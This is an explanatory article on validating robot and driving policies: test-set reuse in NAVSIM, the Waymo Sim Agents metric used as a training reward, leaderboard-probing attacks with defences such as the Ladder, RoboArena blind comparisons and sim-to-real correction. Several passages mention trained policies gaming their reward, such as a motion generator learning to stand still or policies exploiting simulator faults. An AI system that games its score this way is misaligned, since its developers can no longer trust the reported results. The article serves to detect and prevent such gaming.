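Machine-learning researchers usually train a system on a training set, use a validation set to choose between versions, and save a test set to measure the version they chose. Keeping the test set separate prevents memorised inputs and lucky choices between versions from inflating the final score. But a test set changes only the inputs, and no test of that kind can reveal simulator errors or gaps in the scoring rule, so developers also need checks that change other parts of the evaluator.

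### Data splits in NAVSIM

NAVSIM has an official training set, navtrain, and an official test set, navtest, but Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *S2Planner* that version 1.1 has no standard validation set. They chose their planner's checkpoint by its navtest score, a PDMS of 0.8803. They call that result exploratory and decline to rank the planner against DiffusionDrive, which scored 0.881.

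A rough calculation supports this caution. If scores for single scenes have a standard deviation of 0.25, the average over navtest's 12,146 scenes has a standard error of about 0.0023. The best of ten equally good checkpoints would then score about 0.0035 too high. The true figure is probably lower, because checkpoints from one training run tend to do well on the same scenes. An error of this size could easily reverse the order of two planners whose scores differ by 0.0007, but it couldn't explain score gains of several hundredths.

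Lu and colleagues recommend taking a validation set from navtrain and keeping all scenes from a driving log in the same set. Scenes from the same drive can show the same street and cars, so a random split could put near-copies in both sets. Developers would use the validation set for every choice, freeze the system and then run navtest once. This leaves less data for training, and it comes too late for a project that has already used navtest for development, which needs scenes it has never used.

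*Driving on Registers* shows a smaller lapse. For NAVSIM-v2, its developers used a validation set of seven scenes that overlaps with the test set. They disclosed this in a footnote, and the benchmark's authors had accepted it when asked. The developers used the seven scenes to set how heavily their planner, DrivoR, weighs safety and progress when it chooses a path. The scenes also informed how long they trained DrivoR and their decision not to train it on a more aggressive second path.

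The overlap can't have raised the test score much. Even if all seven scenes are among the test's 450 original scenes, and tuning raised each from 0 to 1, the average would rise by only 7/450, or about 0.016. That maximum is still larger than DrivoR's 0.002 lead over its closest rival in the comparison without extra synthetic data. Seven scenes are also too few to choose several weights reliably, so the tuning could just as easily have made the planner worse.

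### Hidden scenes with a public metric

Competition organisers can keep the test answers secret. Waymo, the self-driving company, has run a competition since 2023 for models that simulate traffic. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour. Each model receives a map and one second of recorded movement, then produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds.

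The metric estimates how probable the recorded future was, based on how the 32 simulated versions vary. If a simulated car collides in two of them and the real car didn't collide, the real outcome gets a probability of about 30/32, or 0.94. The realism score is a weighted mean of ten such measures, in which collisions and leaving the road each make up a quarter of the weight.

The rules on Waymo's *Sim Agents* page allow three test submissions every 30 days, and entrants can't see the recorded futures of the test scenes. But the code for the metric is public, so anyone can compute it on training scenes and use it as a reward. Pei, Shi and Shen (2025) did this in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. Their model, SMART-R1, first learns to imitate recorded traffic, then trains with the official metric as its reward, and finally returns to imitation.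 In the reward stage, a simulation with score r gets an advantage of r − 0.77, where 0.77 is roughly the model's average score.

SMART-R1 scored 0.7858 on the hidden test, the highest on the leaderboard at the time of submission. The same network trained only by imitation scored 0.7846. The score is a weighted mean, and the off-road measure accounts for about 60% of the 0.0012 gain. The scenes were hidden, so the model can't have memorised their outcomes. However, the test used the same metric as the reward, so it couldn't expose gaps in the metric.

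Pei and colleagues also report minADE, which the reward did not include. It is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest simulated path, so lower values are better. The results in the table come from a small part of the validation set.

| Training after the base model | Realism score | minADE |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.7734 | 1.3982 |
| Imitation, then more imitation | 0.7730 | 1.4188 |
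| Imitation, then reward | 0.7740 | 1.4216 |
| Imitation, reward, imitation | 0.7746 | 1.4194 |

The reward stage raised the realism score slightly and worsened minADE by 1.7%. More imitation training worsened minADE almost as much, so this is only weak evidence that the reward stage improved realism at the expense of minADE. On the hidden test, SMART-R1 had a better minADE than the version trained only by imitation. These results show little sign of exploitation, though the changes are tiny and have no error bars.

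*RLFTSim* (2026) uses the same metric as a reward, so more than one team now does this. The metric can also rank policies differently from other measures of good driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a model trained on 52 days of human driving had the highest realism score, 0.755, but collided more and completed fewer tasks than policies that scored 0.725. This would matter to anyone who used the score to choose a safe driving policy, though it isn't a fault in a metric meant to measure resemblance to people.

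Keeping test scenes private doesn't prevent mistakes in the scoring code. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) tested driving policies on private scenes and allowed each team three official submissions a month. In October, the organisers corrected an error that had wrongly failed some drives for leaving their corridor. They re-evaluated the existing results, updated the leaderboards and kept the old standings available for comparison. *Driving on Registers* describes a wrong heading calculation and inconsistent comfort limits in another driving benchmark, HUGSIM, whose developers fixed the code and reran every method. Organisers who store submissions and number each version of the evaluator can make such corrections without asking teams to resubmit.

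### Limiting what each submission reveals

Every score from a hidden test reveals a little about its answers, and a competitor can combine these clues. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a competitor submits 100 sets of random answers. The competitor reverses every set that scores below 50%, then takes a majority vote on each question. With k submissions and n questions, the combined answers score about

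Φ(0.8 · √(k/n))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here that is about 60%, although the same method would score 50% on new questions. Blum and Hardt describe an attack of this kind in *The Ladder* (2015) and propose a leaderboard that resists it.

Their leaderboard shows a new score only if a submission beats the team's previous best by more than a set step. It then rounds the score to a multiple of that step. Otherwise, it repeats the old score. In the example, random submissions typically differ from 50% by about 1.6 percentage points, so a step of five points would hide nearly all the clues. With n independent test cases and k submissions, Blum and Hardt prove that the displayed best score is very likely to stay within a constant multiple of

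(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

of the best true score among the submissions. This holds even if the team uses every earlier result to design the next submission. For a test the size of navtest and 1,000 submissions, the expression is about 0.11 before multiplying by the constant. That is as large as the biggest PDMS gain from training in Zhu and colleagues' study of NAVSIM. Actual errors are usually far smaller than such a worst-case limit, but the guarantee alone can't settle close contests.

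Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) address a similar problem in *The reusable holdout*. When an analyst asks a question, such as how accurate a model is, their method computes the answer on both the training set and the held-out set. If the two results differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, the analyst sees only the training result and learns almost nothing new about the held-out data. If they differ by more, the analyst sees the held-out result with random noise added, which uses up one of a fixed number of such answers.

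For a given accuracy, the number of questions the new method can answer can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, but the number of disagreements it can report grows only with roughly the square of that size. In an experiment with random labels, where no model can truly beat 50%, repeated use of an ordinary held-out set produced a model that seemed more than 60% accurate. With the new method, the held-out estimate stayed close to 50%.

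Both methods need many independent test cases, so they would help little with seven scenes or 50 robot trials. Their guarantees also cover only the score the same evaluator would give on new inputs.

### Does repeated testing matter in practice?

Test reuse has done less harm than these examples suggest. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one and 11 to 14 on the other. But the models ranked in almost the same order, and improvements on the old tests corresponded to improvements at least as large on the new ones. If years of reuse had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost their advantage. Recht and colleagues think accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

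Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) examined more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Competitors could check their progress repeatedly on one set of data, while a separate set determined the final ranking. Scores on the two sets usually agreed well, and there was little evidence of substantial overfitting.

These results may not carry over to a policy trained directly on a simulated score. In image recognition, researchers mostly used the test to choose among models trained on other images, so it influenced relatively few decisions. In post-training, the score guides every update to the network. A policy can also exploit a flaw in the simulator or controller in every training and test scene, while a wrong label usually affects one test image, and a model can't learn about it from the training images.

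ReCogDrive's gain held up on NAVSIM's test scenes but became a loss when Zhu and colleagues changed the execution interface. If a test set is large, moderate reuse of its scenes is probably less of a danger than testing with the same physics, controller and scoring rule used in training.

### Blind comparisons on real robots

A test on real robots can replace all of these at once. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) organised such a test, *RoboArena*, at seven universities that use the same type of robot arm. A comparison works as follows:

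1. A central server picks two policies at random and conceals their names.
2. A person at one of the universities arranges a scene and writes an instruction.
3. The robot tries the task with one policy and then the other, from closely matched starting conditions.
4. The person gives each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better policy and explains the choice.

Because human evaluators choose new tasks, developers can't train for a fixed list. Evaluators also notice differences that a success rule leaves out. When comparing two policies, they often gave both the same progress score but still preferred one, for instance because it moved more swiftly or confidently.

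The usual way to turn such preferences into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each policy an ability θ and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

If A's ability is 1 higher than B's, A should win about 73% of their comparisons. This calculation treats all tasks alike, although a task that is very easy or very hard for both policies reveals little about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore sort comparisons into hidden types of task. They use only the preferences to infer these types, how hard each one is, and how well each policy suits it.

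*RoboArena* collected 612 blind comparisons, each between two of seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, it also ran the other five policies on each comparison's task, making 612 × 7 = 4,284 attempts in total, and ranked the policies by average progress. The blind comparisons agreed with this fuller ranking better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy did. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. This check favours *RoboArena* somewhat, because the fuller ranking uses the same tasks and appears to include the attempts from the blind comparisons.

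Ranking policies that perform similarly takes much more data. Seven policies form 21 pairs, so each pair was compared only about 29 times on average. If evaluators preferred one policy 60% of the time, a study would need about 194 direct comparisons of the pair to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. The ranking model reduces this number by also using indirect evidence, such as both policies' results against a third. *RoboColosseum* (2026), a newer system for real-world comparisons, can assign more trials to pairs whose order is uncertain.

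A ranking also doesn't establish that the best policy is good enough to use, and a few hundred attempts will miss rare accidents. Letting evaluators choose their own tasks makes it hard to isolate one factor, such as the camera's position. Atreya and colleagues haven't tested what happens if evaluators deliberately give false ratings. They warn that developers could eventually over-optimise for this test, though they consider this less likely while robot policies remain limited. A policy trained on these preferences might learn to look confident rather than work reliably.

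### Correcting a simulated score with paired trials

Developers who need an actual success rate can combine a few real trials with many simulated ones. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the developers of SONIC, describe how in *Leveraging Correlation Across Test Platforms for Variance-Reduced Metric Estimation*. They run the same policy in n matched scenes, both in reality and in simulation, and in k further scenes in simulation only. If F is a real result, G its simulated partner and G′ a result from the extra simulations, the estimate is

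mean(F) + β · [mean(G′) − mean(G)]

The real trials set the level, so the simulator can be wrong on average without biasing the estimate. The extra simulations correct for the chance that the n scenes were unusually easy or hard. The best value of β is

β = k/(k + n) · Cov(G, F)/Var(G)

which makes the variance of the estimate

Var(F)/n · [1 − k/(k + n) · ρ²]

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results across scenes. Even unlimited simulation can't remove more than a share ρ² of the variance. A correlation of 0.9 can remove up to 81%, but a correlation of 0.5 can remove only 25%.

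Luo and colleagues measured how close a self-driving car came to other vehicles at intersections on real roads. Their simulator reconstructed recorded drives, and its results had a correlation above 0.9 with the real ones. With 138 pairs of real and simulated results and 781 extra simulations, they got an estimate as precise as 807 real samples would have given. Simulation helped very little for a four-legged robot following speed commands, where the correlation was 0.07 and adding 400 simulations to 200 pairs reduced the variance by only 0.3%. A network that learned to predict real results from simulated ones raised the correlation to 0.62, but it needed 50 of the pairs for training. The final variance was about 6% lower than with real trials alone.

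The method assumes that all the scenes are random samples of the conditions the robot will face. It estimates an average, so it can hide rare but dangerous failures. It also uses the same scoring rule as the real trials. If a robot passes by staying upright, the corrected score will still count a trial as a success when the robot skips a jump.

Pairs from an earlier version of the policy can be badly misleading. Suppose a post-trained policy succeeds in 95% of a large number of simulated trials. The developers then run it in 50 paired scenes, where it succeeds 94% of the time in simulation and 70% of the time on the robot. With β set to 1 for simplicity, the estimate is

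0.95 + (0.70 − 0.94) = 0.71

Suppose the developers had measured the correction before post-training, when the policy succeeded 60% of the time in simulation and 58% on the robot. They would have subtracted 0.02 from the new policy's simulated score of 0.95 and reported 0.93. That correction was right for the old policy, but post-training may have taught the new one to exploit the simulator. The paired simulation and robot results must come from the optimised policy, and the developers shouldn't have used them to choose that policy.

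Post-training can also make the extra simulations less useful. When the policy succeeds in 94% of simulated trials, the results hardly distinguish easy scenes from hard ones. With a real success rate of 0.71, the correlation between simulated and real results can't exceed 0.39, so simulation can remove at most 15% of the variance in the estimate. The 95% interval would run from about 0.59 to 0.83, barely narrower than with the 50 real trials alone. A continuous measure, such as tracking error, may keep more useful variation than a pass or fail result.

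### Drift penalties and domain randomisation

Developers sometimes cite training safeguards as reasons to trust the final score. One is the KL penalty, which can reduce exploitation by keeping the model close to its original behaviour. SMART-R1 got its best realism score with the middle of three penalty strengths. A penalty a tenth as strong gave a lower realism score and a worse minADE, and one ten times stronger left the realism score below its starting point.

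However, the penalty doesn't change the test, and Yue and colleagues' motion generator learned to stand still even with a penalty. Developers may also use the final score to choose the penalty's strength, which makes that score part of the selection process.

Domain randomisation often helps a policy work on a real robot. But if the test draws new values for friction and mass from the same ranges as training, only the inputs are new, and the physics equations, controller and scoring rule are unchanged. If the policy exploits a fault in these that is present at every friction value, the fault will still raise its score. Testing with values outside the training ranges is more demanding, but a different simulator or a real robot can expose errors that no choice of values would.

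### Which checks to run first

Each method detects some problems and misses others.

| Method | Chance | Simulator error | Incomplete criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh episodes and repeated training runs | yes | no | no |
| Separate validation and test sets | prevents lucky selection on the test | no | no |
| Hidden test, Ladder or reusable holdout | limits overfitting from repeated use | no | no |
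| Second simulator | only with enough trials | errors the simulators don't share | no |
| New tracker or execution interface | only with enough trials | dependence on the old controller, but not wrong physics | no |
| Separate scoring rule or watching videos | only with enough trials | only visible faults | what the new rule or viewer covers |
| Paired real trials of the final policy | measures the uncertainty | yes, on average | only with a separate judgement of the task |
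| Blind comparisons on real robots | with enough comparisons | yes | what the evaluators notice |
| Drift penalty or domain randomisation | no | may reduce exploitation but doesn't measure it | a drift penalty may reduce exploitation but doesn't measure it |

A sensible order starts with the cheapest checks, so that developers don't spend robot time on a policy that a video would have ruled out:

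1. Before training, divide the data by recording and write down what the robot should do, including behaviour that the reward ignores. Keep at least one measure of that behaviour out of training and selection.
2. Choose the checkpoint on validation data, then test it on fresh episodes. Repeat the training from several random starting points if possible.
3. Watch a random sample of attempts and compute the reserved measures. This would quickly reveal a robot that stands still or a jump that never leaves the ground.
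4. Change the simulator, the controller and the execution interface one at a time. Test the policy from before post-training as well, because gain transfer depends on both.
5. Run the final policy on the robot in randomly chosen scenes, paired with simulations, and have someone who doesn't know which policy is running judge the task. If a filter rejects some outputs, include a random sample of those wherever it is safe.

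The last step needs more trials than most of the robot studies have run. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in real success from 50% to 70%, developers would need about 93 separate trials of each policy. If they then retrain the policy to fix the failures they saw, those trials become part of development, and they need new trials to test the new version.
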